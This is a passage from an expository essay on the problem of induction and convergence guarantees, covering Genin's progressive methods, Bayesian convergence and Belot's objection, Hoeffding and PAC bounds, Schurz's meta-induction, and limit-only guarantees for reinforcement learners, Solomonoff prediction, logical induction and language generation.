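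The theorem assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. It also requires that the possible answers can be listed so that none comes before a simpler one. Here, one hypothesis is simpler than another if, in some case where the first is true, versions of the second can approximate it as closely as one likes. "Fair" is simpler than "biased" because a slight bias is close to fairness. A model that predicts an outcome from two variables is simpler than one that adds a third, because the third may have only a tiny effect.

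For any α above zero, Genin constructs an α-progressive method in these steps:

1. Test the first answer on the list, then "the first or the second", then "the first, second or third", and so on.
2. Use a separate part of the sample for each test, so that the results are independent.
3. Choose tests whose own reversals are small, allowing α/2 for the first, α/4 for the second and so on, so that the total stays within α.
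4. Find the first test that does not reject its hypothesis, and give the last answer included in it.

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for every limit on the chance of error, some method respects that limit and converges to the hypothesis if it is true. "The coin is biased" is verifiable in this sense, though no single method respects every limit at once. Seeing a white raven, by contrast, verifies "not all ravens are black" with no risk of error. Genin shows that, for any statistically verifiable hypothesis, some method can verify it while keeping reversals below any chosen limit.

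### A razor for chances

A version of Ockham's razor follows from the argument about slight biases. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of answering "biased" after 100 tosses of a fair coin. Consistency requires this chance to fall close to zero eventually. If the coin is instead very slightly biased, "biased" is the right answer, but the chance of giving it still falls by nearly 30 percentage points. A method that keeps every such fall to at most 5 points can therefore never have more than a 5% chance of answering "biased" when the coin is fair. In general, an α-progressive method's chance of giving an answer more complex than the truth is never more than α.

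This excludes someone who answers "biased" for the first million tosses whatever happens, since with a fair coin the chance of that answer would be 100%. But it does not exclude someone who answers "fair" for the first million tosses regardless of the results and then uses one of Genin's methods. If the coin is fair, this person's chance of being right starts at 1 and later dips by at most α. If the coin is biased, the chance starts at 0, so it cannot fall from there. "Fair" is therefore still a permissible answer after a million heads in a row. In the raven problem, such delays were ruled out by the second aim, speed, but a method can be progressive without being fast.

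The razor is also weaker than the one for ravens because it limits how often a method gives a complex answer but does not forbid that answer on any particular evidence. Suppose 100 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The chance of exactly this sequence is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for any coin, so changing a method's answer from "fair" to "biased" in this one case barely changes its chances of giving either answer. Genin's theorem justifies a policy as a whole, across all the samples someone might draw. The theorem is also about a list of separate answers, so it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.60 to one of 0.90 after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

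### What a Bayesian expects

Bayesians replace answers with degrees of belief, which they treat as probabilities. They start with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to all the possibilities. After each observation they rule out whatever it contradicts and rescale the rest to get *posterior* probabilities. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) restates a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1953, which implies that a coherent Bayesian is certain in advance of converging to the truth. For each hypothesis about the data, the Bayesian's own prior assigns probability 1 to the prediction that the hypothesis's posterior probability will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

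A Bayesian might give "all ravens are black" a probability of 1/2, the first white raven being the first one observed 1/4, its being the second 1/8, and so on. After n black ravens, the probability that all are black is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 0.999 when n is 10.

A different prior gives very different opinions. Suppose another Bayesian is 99% sure that the first white raven will be number 1,000,001, and gives every other possibility some share of the remaining 1%. After a million black ravens, this person is more than 99% sure that the next will be white. If it is black, that possibility is ruled out, and the probability that all ravens are black begins to rise towards 1. Both Bayesians converge in every possible world. Choosing priors this way, we can get almost any opinions for as long as we like without giving up convergence.

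Bayesians who believe that a coin has some fixed but unknown chance of heads have a little less freedom. Seeing a head can never lower their probability that the next toss lands heads, so they cannot reason counter-inductively. But this does not fix the size of their estimates. If the prior density for a chance p of heads is proportional to p³⁰⁰, the estimate after 60 heads in 100 tosses is 361/402, or about 0.90, which is close to the estimate from the rule that adds 300 imaginary heads.

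### Belot's charge of arrogance

Doob's theorem measures success by the agent's own prior. Someone who is sure that a coin has a one-third chance of heads is also sure of converging to the truth, but will be wrong if the coin has any other chance of heads. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), objects that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", because Bayesians are certain of success even when the question is so difficult that failure is the typical outcome.

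Belot's examples concern questions about endless sequences of zeros and ones, such as whether a sequence is eventually constant. The unanswerable question of whether there are finitely or infinitely many black swans has the same structure. Belot considers open-minded priors, meaning those for which no finite evidence settles the agent's opinion for good. Whatever the agent has seen, some further run of swans would raise its probability for "finitely many" to at least one half, and another would lower it below one half. An opponent who chooses the swans can therefore make the agent keep changing sides forever.

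Belot proves that for an open-minded prior, sequences like this are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is topologically small if it is a countable union of negligible sets, each of which some further evidence could always rule out. The sequences on which an open-minded agent does not change sides forever form a small set, yet the agent gives that set a probability of 1.

A Bayesian can reply that this notion of size is a poor guide to what we should expect. By the same standard, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no limiting frequency, because at any point enough further heads would bring the share of heads close to 1, and enough further tails would bring it close to 0. Anyone who thinks a coin has a fixed chance of heads gives probability zero to what is typical in this sense. Belot acknowledges that topological and probabilistic notions of size can clash. *Pride and Probability*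 also finds that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

The reply weakens Belot's appeal to typical sequences, but part of the objection remains. An open-minded agent can work out in detail which sequences of swans would make it fail, yet it must still assign them probability zero.

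### Bayesians who can doubt their own success

Some Bayesians respond by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The result in the raven problem depends mostly on this rule. If the probabilities for the position of the first white raven add up to 1/2, the total for positions after n must shrink to zero as n grows, so the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 if every raven observed is black.

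Without the rule, an agent can give each position a probability of zero and still give 1/2 to there being a white raven somewhere. After any number of black ravens, infinitely many positions remain, and their joint probability is still 1/2. The probability that all ravens are black therefore stays at 1/2 forever. This agent is more modest, because it gives probability 1/2 to never being convinced of the truth.

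It can also make an agent certain of a falsehood. Suppose the agent thinks that one of two machines, equally likely, chose the position of the first white raven. Machine A chooses number 1 with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Machine B gives each number a probability of zero. Whichever number turns up, its probability was positive under A and zero under B, so the agent becomes certain that A chose it, even if B did. The agent can foresee this. *Deceptive Credences* argues that the beliefs that Adam Elga, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed as modest replies to Belot are deceptive.

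Countable additivity also gives Bayesians something close to a deadline for getting near the truth. The first Bayesian above gives a probability of 1/2,048 to the first white raven coming after number 10. In every other case, the posterior is within 0.001 of the truth from the tenth raven on. In general, a Bayesian who accepts countable additivity can set aside an event of as small a probability as they like and then find, for each degree of accuracy, a single time from which the posterior is that accurate in all other cases. This is *almost-uniform* convergence. The deadline depends on the prior, and it is much later for the Bayesian who expects raven number 1,000,001 to be white.

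In 2021, Nielsen proposed two conditions as necessary and sufficient for this kind of convergence without countable additivity. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, show that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In their counterexample, the agent is certain of converging and can find a deadline for any one degree of accuracy by setting aside some improbable event, but no single improbable event works for every degree. They also prove that some priors without countable additivity converge almost uniformly, so a modest Bayesian need not always give up such deadlines.

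### Testing a prior from outside

The statistician David Freedman judged priors by the true chances instead of by the agent's own expectations. As Belot explains, a prior is *consistent* at a hypothesis if, were that hypothesis true, the posterior would with probability one concentrate ever more tightly around it. A consistent prior has this property at every hypothesis under consideration. Someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is one third has a prior that is consistent at that hypothesis and at no other.

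Freedman proved that for coins and dice, which have finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood, however small, of every hypothesis. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this kind of open-mindedness is not enough. For any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first and yet leads the agent to the second when the first is true. Priors that always lead to the truth still exist, but in the topological sense they are not typical.

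Lin proposes using consistency to constrain priors. Bayesians have often struggled to say what makes a prior reasonable, beyond obeying the laws of probability. Because the Bayesian rule ties later beliefs to the prior, a requirement on the long run restricts which priors someone may start with, much as stability linked the ornithologist's later answers to the present one. Lin says that these constraints are surprisingly strong in some problems, and imply a version of Ockham's razor in curve fitting.

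Testing whether a coin is fair shows how such a constraint works. A Bayesian who spreads the whole prior smoothly over the possible chances of heads, from 0 to 1, gives the value 0.5 a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. To converge to "fair" when the coin is fair, they must reserve some probability for that one value. If they give it 1/2 and spread the other half evenly, 50 heads in 100 tosses raise the probability that the coin is fair to about 0.89.

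But any amount above zero meets the requirement. If they reserve only one part in a million for fairness, its probability is still below 1 in 100,000 after the same 100 tosses. Even if exactly half the tosses land heads, that probability reaches one half only after about 1.6 trillion tosses.

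## Can a method be given guarantees for finite time instead?

That Bayesian will come to believe that a fair coin is fair, but nobody can toss a coin 1.6 trillion times. Another response to the short-run problem is to drop the limit and prove something about a specific number of observations. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved many theorems of this kind, which replace "eventually" with a number by either assuming more about the world or guaranteeing less.

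### 738 tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin n times and estimates its chance of heads, p, by the observed share, hₙ. If the tosses are independent and p never changes, then for any margin c

P(|hₙ − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2e^(−2nc²)

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published this inequality in 1963. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, which requires 738 tosses. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence requires 18,445. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra tosses than reducing the error, and 1,060 are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence.

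The same 738 tosses are enough for every value of p, so this is a statistical form of uniform convergence. No fixed number of tosses is enough to tell whether a coin is exactly fair, but someone who only wants to estimate p to within 0.05 can ignore very slight biases.

Requiring a finite-time guarantee gives a reason to prefer 0.60 to 0.90 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the straight rule's estimate after 100 tosses has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.136 of the chance of heads, whatever that chance is. The rule that adds 300 imaginary heads fails this standard because its estimate is never below 0.75, so it always misses by more than 0.136 if the chance of heads is 0.60. Laplace's rule meets the standard because its estimate is always within 0.01 of the straight rule's. So the standard doesn't select a single rule, but any two rules that meet it will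 probably give estimates within about 0.27 of each other.

This guarantee assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance is constant. Reichenbach assumed neither, and without these assumptions 738 observations may provide very little information. Suppose an ornithologist observes 740 ravens from ten families of 74, and all the ravens in a family have the same colour. If the families' colours are independent, the ornithologist has in effect made ten draws, and the margin is about 0.43.

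Sometimes people can make the assumptions true. Someone who mixes Peirce's bag of beans well, and puts each bean back after drawing it, gets independent draws from a fixed proportion. But nobody can draw at random from ravens that have not hatched yet. Assuming a constant chance for them means assuming a version of Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past.

### Probably approximately correct

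Hoeffding's inequality covers one estimate at a time. A learner who uses the same data to choose among many rules may also pick a bad rule that did well on the sample by luck. Suppose an ornithologist wants to predict a raven's sex from its weight, and considers 1,000 rules of the form "male if it weighs at least t grams". The chance that some rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by 0.05 or more is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single rule. Keeping this bound below 5% takes 2,120 ravens, compared with 738 for a single rule.

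With that many ravens, the ornithologist can choose the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. That rule's true error rate is at most 0.05 above its sample error rate. Its sample error rate is no higher than the best rule's, and the best rule's sample error rate is at most 0.05 above its true error rate. So, with 95% confidence, the chosen rule's true error rate is within 0.10 of the lowest among the thousand rules.

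The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the general standard, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in 1984. In the version that Sterkenburg (2024) gives in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a class of rules is learnable if some method meets the following condition. For every ε and δ above zero there is a sample size from which on, whatever the distribution of the data,

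P(error of the chosen rule ≤ lowest error in the class + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

A class of rules, even an infinite one, is learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The weight rules have dimension 1 because they can label a single raven either male or female, but no rule labels the lighter of two ravens male and the heavier one female. The sample size needed to learn a class grows roughly in proportion to its dimension.

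Philosophers took an interest in these results after Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni published *Reliable Reasoning* in 2007. They call a method reliable if it has a guarantee of this kind, a different sense of the word from convergence in every possible world. Sterkenburg warns that the guarantee applies before the learner draws the sample. A 95% guarantee means that the method will choose a good rule from about 95% of samples, not that the rule the ornithologist ends up with has a 95% chance of being good.

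Sterkenburg uses the theory to defend a limited form of Ockham's razor. A class with a lower VC dimension has a better guarantee, so learners have a reason to express what they already know as a simple class. The argument applies to classes of rules, not to individual rules, so a thousand bizarre rules also require 2,120 ravens, provided the ornithologist chooses the rules before seeing the data.

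The guarantee also does not ensure that the best rule in the class is any good. If weight has nothing to do with sex, the ornithologist will probably find a rule almost as good as the best of the thousand, but it will be nearly useless. A class with only one rule has the lowest possible dimension, but it leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore recommends the simplest class that background knowledge allows. Kelly objects that people act on their beliefs and may thereby change the distribution the data came from. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the theory's scope. He also notes that the theory does not easily explain why deep neural networks do well on new cases.

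### Rates without deadlines

Some methods work without a restricted class. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that the expected error of certain methods approaches the lowest any rule could achieve, whatever the distribution. One such method classifies each new case by a vote among the most similar cases seen so far.

But no single rate of convergence holds for these methods across all distributions. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proves that for any method and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than the corresponding number at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that this distribution stays the same as the sample grows, whereas ordinary worst-case results allow a different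 one for each sample size.

For example, suppose there are infinitely many species of bird, with no pattern to which ones migrate. A learner can only guess about species it has not seen. If enough of the birds belong to rare species, the share of birds from unseen species can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, classify the rates that are possible when the class contains rules with errors as close to zero as one likes. Leaving aside trivial classes, they find only three cases:

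| Best rate for every distribution | Example of a class |
|---|---|
| Exponential: error at most Ce^(−cn) | Weight rules with t a whole number of grams |
| Linear: error at most C/n | Weight rules with t any real number |
| Arbitrarily slow | All rules |

A game separates the first two cases. An opponent names a weight, the learner guesses the sex, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The opponent may continue as long as some rule in the class fits all the declarations. If t can be any real number, the opponent can always name a weight between the heaviest female and the lightest male so far, and never has to stop. If t must be a whole number, the learner can guess "female" until the first male appears. Only finitely many rules then remain, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. Until that male appears, nobody can set a limit on the number of mistakes, just as nobody could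 limit in advance the retractions of the learner who had to identify a starting number. A harder game, in which the opponent names one case, then two at once, then three, separates linear rates from arbitrarily slow ones.

In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) drop the assumption that the class contains nearly perfect rules. They find that finite classes still have exponential rates. The same two games divide the infinite classes into three groups, with rates that are nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow.

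Even an exponential rate does not give a deadline, because the constants C and c may depend on the unknown distribution. Suppose species come in groups, with one species in the first group, two in the second and so on. Suppose also that all migratory species belong to a single group. Bousquet and colleagues show that this class has an exponential rate although its VC dimension is infinite. But suppose every bird the learner meets comes from a group of a million equally common species, about half of them migratory with no pattern to which ones. After 1,000 birds the learner's expected error is still almost 50%. It falls below 1% only after about 3.9 million birds, and a larger group would take longer.

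A learner could also give absurd answers for the first million birds without changing its rate, since the bound would still hold with a larger C. The short-run problem therefore applies to rates of this kind as much as to convergence.

### Betting on track records

Unlike PAC learning, Schurz's *meta-induction* needs no assumptions about how the data arise, but it guarantees only that a forecaster will do nearly as well as the best available method. It develops Reichenbach's suggestion that we should keep consulting a clairvoyant whose record is good.

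In each round, m methods predict the next event, which is a number from 0 to 1 (say, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain). The meta-inductivist sees these predictions before making its own. A prediction's loss is its distance from the event, and its score is 1 minus the loss.

Copying whichever method was right last time can fail badly. In an example from Briesen, two methods always make opposite predictions and take turns being right. Each is right half the time, but someone who copies the method that was right last time is always wrong.

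Schurz instead averages the predictions, giving each method a weight of

e^(η × total score so far), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)) after n rounds

In Briesen's example, the two total scores never differ by more than 1, and η shrinks, so the forecast approaches one half. The average loss per round also approaches one half, the same as for each of the two methods.

The theorem is that after any number of rounds n, whatever the events have been,

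average score ≥ best method's average score − 1.78√(ln m/n)

Multiplying by n shows that the forecaster's *regret*, its total loss so far minus that of the best method, is at most 1.78√(n ln m). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 85 units of loss.

A standard bound is much smaller. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) show in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that someone who knows the number of rounds in advance can choose η to keep regret below √((n/2) ln m), or about 34 units here. For this measure of loss, no strategy can guarantee substantially less regret when there are many methods and many rounds.

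Schurz's constant is larger for two reasons. If η has to change because nobody knows when the game will end, the main term doubles, to about 68. There is also a small extra term, √(ln m/8), which is about 0.5 here. Schurz's formula covers both terms with a single constant. Their sum is largest relative to √(n ln m) in the first round, where the ratio is √2 + 1/√8, or about 1.77. The constant 1.78 is therefore correct, but larger than necessary when n is large.

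A regret of 34 over 1,000 rounds averages 0.034 per round, but the losses can be spread unevenly. The bound would still hold if the meta-inductivist were completely wrong in the first 33 rounds, while the best method was right, and then matched that method for the other 967.

Schurz's bound rules this out because it applies after every round, not just the thousandth. Someone who is completely wrong for the first k rounds while the best method is right has a regret of k, and with 10 methods the bound allows this only if k is at most 7. A bound of 1.78√(n ln m) after every round is a better short-run guarantee than a bound of 34 units at the end.

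According to Briesen, only Schurz's weighting is optimal in the short run, which would solve the problem of having too many acceptable rules. If optimality means satisfying Schurz's bound, this claim is too strong. With 10 methods, one could replace the first forecast with any number from 0 to 1, follow Schurz's weights afterwards, and still satisfy the bound after every round. The change adds at most one unit to the total loss, and the constant in the bound is large enough to cover it. But the bound allows far less deviation than convergence does. For example, adding 0.30 to the forecasts for a million rounds would violate the bound in some cases.

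### Which methods are in the pool?

A method can have small regret and still make terrible forecasts. If all ten methods are wrong all the time, so is the meta-inductivist. If a real clairvoyant exists but is not among the ten, the meta-inductivist can do far worse than the clairvoyant without violating the guarantee.

Schurz accepts this and argues that nobody could do better. As in Putnam's argument against Carnap, any method fails on some possible sequence of events that another method predicts perfectly. A method can therefore be optimal only among those whose predictions it can use, and this is the only kind of optimality Schurz claims.

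That is a good reply to someone who wants a method that beats every possible rival, but it doesn't settle which methods belong in the pool. Suppose that after 100 green emeralds the pool contains one method that always predicts green and 99 that predict green up to emerald 100 and blue from then on. All have perfect records, so they get equal weights, and the meta-inductivist gives blue a weight of 99%. If later emeralds are green, the forecasts favour blue for the first eight of them, and the total loss is between eight and nine units. The bound limits the loss from Goodman's riddle in such a case, but it gives no reason to expect green at emerald 101.

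People also invent new methods, whereas Schurz's theorem assumes a fixed, finite pool. Sterkenburg objected in 2019 that scientists do not have such a pool. Schurz replies that the result extends to a growing pool if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The formula suggests why, since (ln m)/n still shrinks to zero if the number of methods m after n rounds is n². If m is eⁿ, (ln m)/n is always 1 and the bound allows any forecast. Even with this extension, the guarantee does not cover methods that nobody has thought of.

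Meta-induction also does not directly justify ordinary induction, which predicts events from past events rather than from the track records of other methods. Schurz therefore adds that scientific methods have predicted better than their rivals, so a meta-inductivist should now give them most of the weight. This argument relies on experience but is not circular, because the case for meta-induction is mathematical.

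Briesen doubts that this step achieves enough. It supports the current predictions of scientific methods, but perhaps not the methods themselves. It also covers only predictions of particular events, whereas scientists want general laws. And if meta-induction is optimal, it is unclear why scientists should go on using anything else.

### The straight rule for methods

Briesen proposes a simpler alternative that stays closer to Reichenbach. He calls a method reliable if the limiting relative frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, say 0.8, and recommends using the straight rule to estimate this frequency. If a reliable method is available, using the straight rule will eventually reveal that it is reliable, and if there are none, nobody can find one.

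This is Reichenbach's argument with a different aim, which removes the objection about a clairvoyant who succeeds in a world where events have no limiting frequency. A reliable method, in Briesen's sense, must itself have a limiting frequency of success, and the straight rule will find that frequency. As in Schurz's second step, Briesen then appeals to the past record of science to argue that scientific methods are the reliable ones.

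He thinks this approach, unlike meta-induction, also works for methods that produce general laws, because we can count how many of their laws are false. But we can count only the laws that evidence has already refuted. If a method has proposed a hundred laws and none has been refuted yet, they could all be true or all be false, so we have no observed share of true laws to project with the straight rule.

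The greater drawback, which Briesen acknowledges, is that his guarantee again holds only in the limit and that infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. Suppose scientists have been right in 95 of 100 predictions and astrologers in 50 of 100. Someone might add 300 imaginary failures to the scientists' record and 300 imaginary successes to the astrologers', which makes the estimates about 0.24 for the scientists and 0.88 for the astrologers. Only the astrologers then pass the threshold. As the real records grow, both estimates still converge to the correct limits if those limits exist. Under Schurz's bound, this person's losses would count from the first prediction on, whereas Briesen has to rely on the claim that the straight rule is simpler.

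## Which guarantees for AI systems hold only in the limit?

Theorems about AI systems, like the guarantees of Briesen and Schurz, differ in whether they limit early errors. Four well-known theorems concern agents that learn to act well, predictors of data, programs that reason about mathematics, and generators of text. For each, we can ask which worlds the theorem covers, whether the same deadline holds in all those worlds, and whether anything limits the system's early behaviour.

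### Agents that eventually act well

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, here a number from 0 to 1. Its environment determines what it receives. A discount gives later rewards less weight. With weights γₜ, the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from step t on is the expected weighted average of the rewards still to come:

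V = (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + ...)/(γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + ...)

Let V be a policy's value from a given point onward, and V* the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if the gap V* − V tends to zero in every one of them. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that no deterministic policy meets this standard for the class of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate, whatever computable discount is used.

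Suppose the discount is 1% per step and a policy can press one of two buttons, "up" or "down". In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. Each time a policy begins a run of 29 downs, it falls at least 1/8 short of the best value, so an asymptotically optimal policy must stop starting such runs after some step T. A second environment is identical, except that after step T "down" gives a reward of 1 from the 29th consecutive press onwards. The policy never presses "down" enough times in a row to discover this reward, so it gets at most 1/2, while pressing "down" throughout would be worth about 3/4.

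The proof fails for a policy that chooses at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build a policy they call Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it sometimes completes long sequences of exploratory actions. They proved that its gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided that the discount does not make it more and more far-sighted over time.

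Lattimore and Hutter also considered a weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap over all steps so far tend to zero. Their policy uses Putnam's list method. It finds the first environment on a list that fits the observations and acts as would be best in that environment. At step n it also has probability 1/n of starting a burst of about log n random actions. By the millionth step it has made about 14 bursts, with about a hundred random actions in all. No computer could run this policy, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. No computable deterministic policy can meet the weaker standard, because a computable environment can give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

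*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that starts with a prior over a list of environments. The agent repeatedly draws one at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as would be best in that environment. In every environment on the list, the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance tends to zero, but the gap itself need not. In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps checking whether a better path has opened, and although these checks become rarer, each one loses no less reward than before.

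| Standard | What must tend to zero | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | Impossible for deterministic policies; Inq achieves it |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling achieves it for any list of environments |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far | Possible with a constant discount rate; impossible for deterministic policies with some more far-sighted discounts |

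The last entry concerns discounts such as γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), under which half the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t. A reward can then be worth finding even if the search takes another t steps. An agent that repeatedly explored for that long would keep lowering its average reward.

None of these results gives a single time step by which the agent is nearly optimal in every environment, for much the same reason as with the ravens. If "down" gives no reward in one environment but gives a reward of 1 from step n onward in another, an agent that is nearly optimal in the first by step n will rarely press "down", so at that step it is far from optimal in the second. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes this large.

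The definition also places no restriction on early behaviour, because it compares an agent only with what is still achievable. An agent could press the wrong button for a million steps, then follow Inq, and still be asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent stuck forever in a terrible state also counts as optimal. Regret includes past losses, and Leike and colleagues prove that average regret tends to zero if the environment allows recovery from mistakes. But averaging also shrinks the effect of a million lost rewards at the start towards zero.

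### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff's formula for prediction has a stronger guarantee. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) begins with a simple version that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. This version gives every computable probability distribution over such sequences a positive starting weight, averages their predictions, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If any of these distributions generates the data, the predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities.

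There is also a limit on the errors along the way. Let the loss of a prediction be −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If a distribution μ has starting weight w, the average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that μ gives it. So at every time, and for every sequence,

total loss of the average ≤ total loss of μ + log₂(1/w)

Suppose that a computable law fixes the whole sequence and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The total loss can then never exceed 100. The predictor can give the actual next digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, and a probability of 0.10 or less at most 30 times. A predictor that was this badly wrong for a million steps would violate the bound. Solomonoff measured the error by the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities. The expected total of these squares, over the whole endless sequence, is at most

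½ ln(1/w)

or about 35 in this example.

The bound therefore limits early behaviour in each world, but the limit depends on the world. Infinitely many weights must sum to at most 1, so some are arbitrarily close to zero, and no single number limits the errors in every world. In Solomonoff's approach, the weight of a law is roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of its shortest program. The bound allows more errors when the law is more complex, and an observer who does not know the law does not know how complex it is.

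The length of the shortest program also depends on the universal machine, the computer that runs the programs. For any two machines, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Suppose a sequence starts with a million ones. On a suitably odd machine, "ones for the first million places, then zeros" might have a 10-bit program and "always ones" a 30-bit program. If we ignore other laws, the predictor then assigns the next digit about a million times more probability of being 0 than of being 1. If the digit is 1, the predictor loses about 20 bits. The bound allows this, because it permits a loss of up to 30 bits when the true law has a 30-bit program.

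Putnam's argument implies that no computer can carry out this method exactly. The version that Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin developed comes slightly closer to being computable, since a program can produce approximations that converge to each of its predictions. But someone who has to make a prediction must stop the program before knowing how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the result is again a computable predictor, which lacks the universal guarantee.

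### Beliefs about mathematics

A computer may have a program's full code and still lack the time to run it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what probabilities a reasoner should assign in such cases. Each day, a deductive process adds proved statements to a list, and the reasoner assigns a probability to every statement, proved or not. That probability serves as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true.

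Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible profits are not, considering every assignment of truth values consistent with the statements proved so far. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion for any deductive process. The algorithm limits the traders' budgets, pools the traders into one firm, and each day sets prices at which the firm can gain only a tiny amount. The guarantee does not depend on the order in which proofs arrive. The probabilities converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of logic and probability.

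Convergence alone does not constrain what a reasoner believes before the answer is available. The reasoner could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and drop one of these beliefs only when the program finishes. The paper therefore also proves results about questions that are still open. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. On day n, the reasoner's probabilities for the three possible outputs on input n sum to nearly 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. But "nearly" again means only that the error shrinks to zero as n grows.

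The logical induction criterion has the short-run problem because changing a reasoner's beliefs on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns every statement a probability of zero on the 23rd day and is still a logical inductor. It could do the same on each of the first million days. To exploit a reasoner, a trader must make unlimited profit, and it can make only a limited profit on finitely many days.

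Even for a single statement, no general method can calculate when the probability will be accurate. Every provable statement eventually gets a probability above 99%, and stays there, and the same holds for any other level below 100%. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for each statement and each level. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once:

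1. Look for a proof. If the statement is provable, this search succeeds.
2. Look for a missed deadline. If the statement is not provable, its probability approaches a number below 1, so it must miss the deadline for some level.

One of the searches would always succeed, but no program can decide provability in general. The deadlines therefore exist, but nobody can compute them all. This is worse than the situation with Solomonoff's bound, where the deadline differs from world to world but anyone who knows the law's weight can calculate the limit on errors.

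### Generating a language without identifying it

Gold's learner must eventually identify the language, which is impossible for many classes. In 2024 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner must eventually produce only strings from the language that have not yet appeared. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes this as a game against an adversary, who picks a language and shows its strings in any order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can win for every list of infinite languages.

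An example with whole numbers as the strings shows how much easier this is. Suppose every language contains all the even numbers and either finitely many odd numbers or all of them. Gold's argument, applied to the odd numbers, shows that no learner can identify every such language. But a learner that always names an even number it has not seen is right from the start.

For other lists, the learner can use the following method at step t:

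1. Take the first t languages on the list and remove any that lacks a string seen so far.
2. Of the rest, keep each language that lies entirely inside every remaining language before it.
3. Produce a new string from the last language kept.

Any language listed before the true one either contains all of the true language or lacks one of its strings. If it lacks one, that string eventually appears and the method removes the language. Once all such languages are gone, the method always keeps the true language, so the last language kept is either the true one or one that lies inside it, and the new string is correct. Choosing too small a language is a mistake in Gold's task but does no harm here.

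Convergence is still only pointwise. Suppose that each language contains the numbers from 1 to n, for some n, and then either only the even numbers above n or only the odd ones. After the adversary has shown the numbers from 1 to n, any new number is wrong for one of the two languages with that n. Since n can be as large as we like, no single deadline works for every language. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that the time of success may depend on both the language and the order of its strings. It follows work from 2025 that defined stricter standards, under which the time depends only on the language or on neither.

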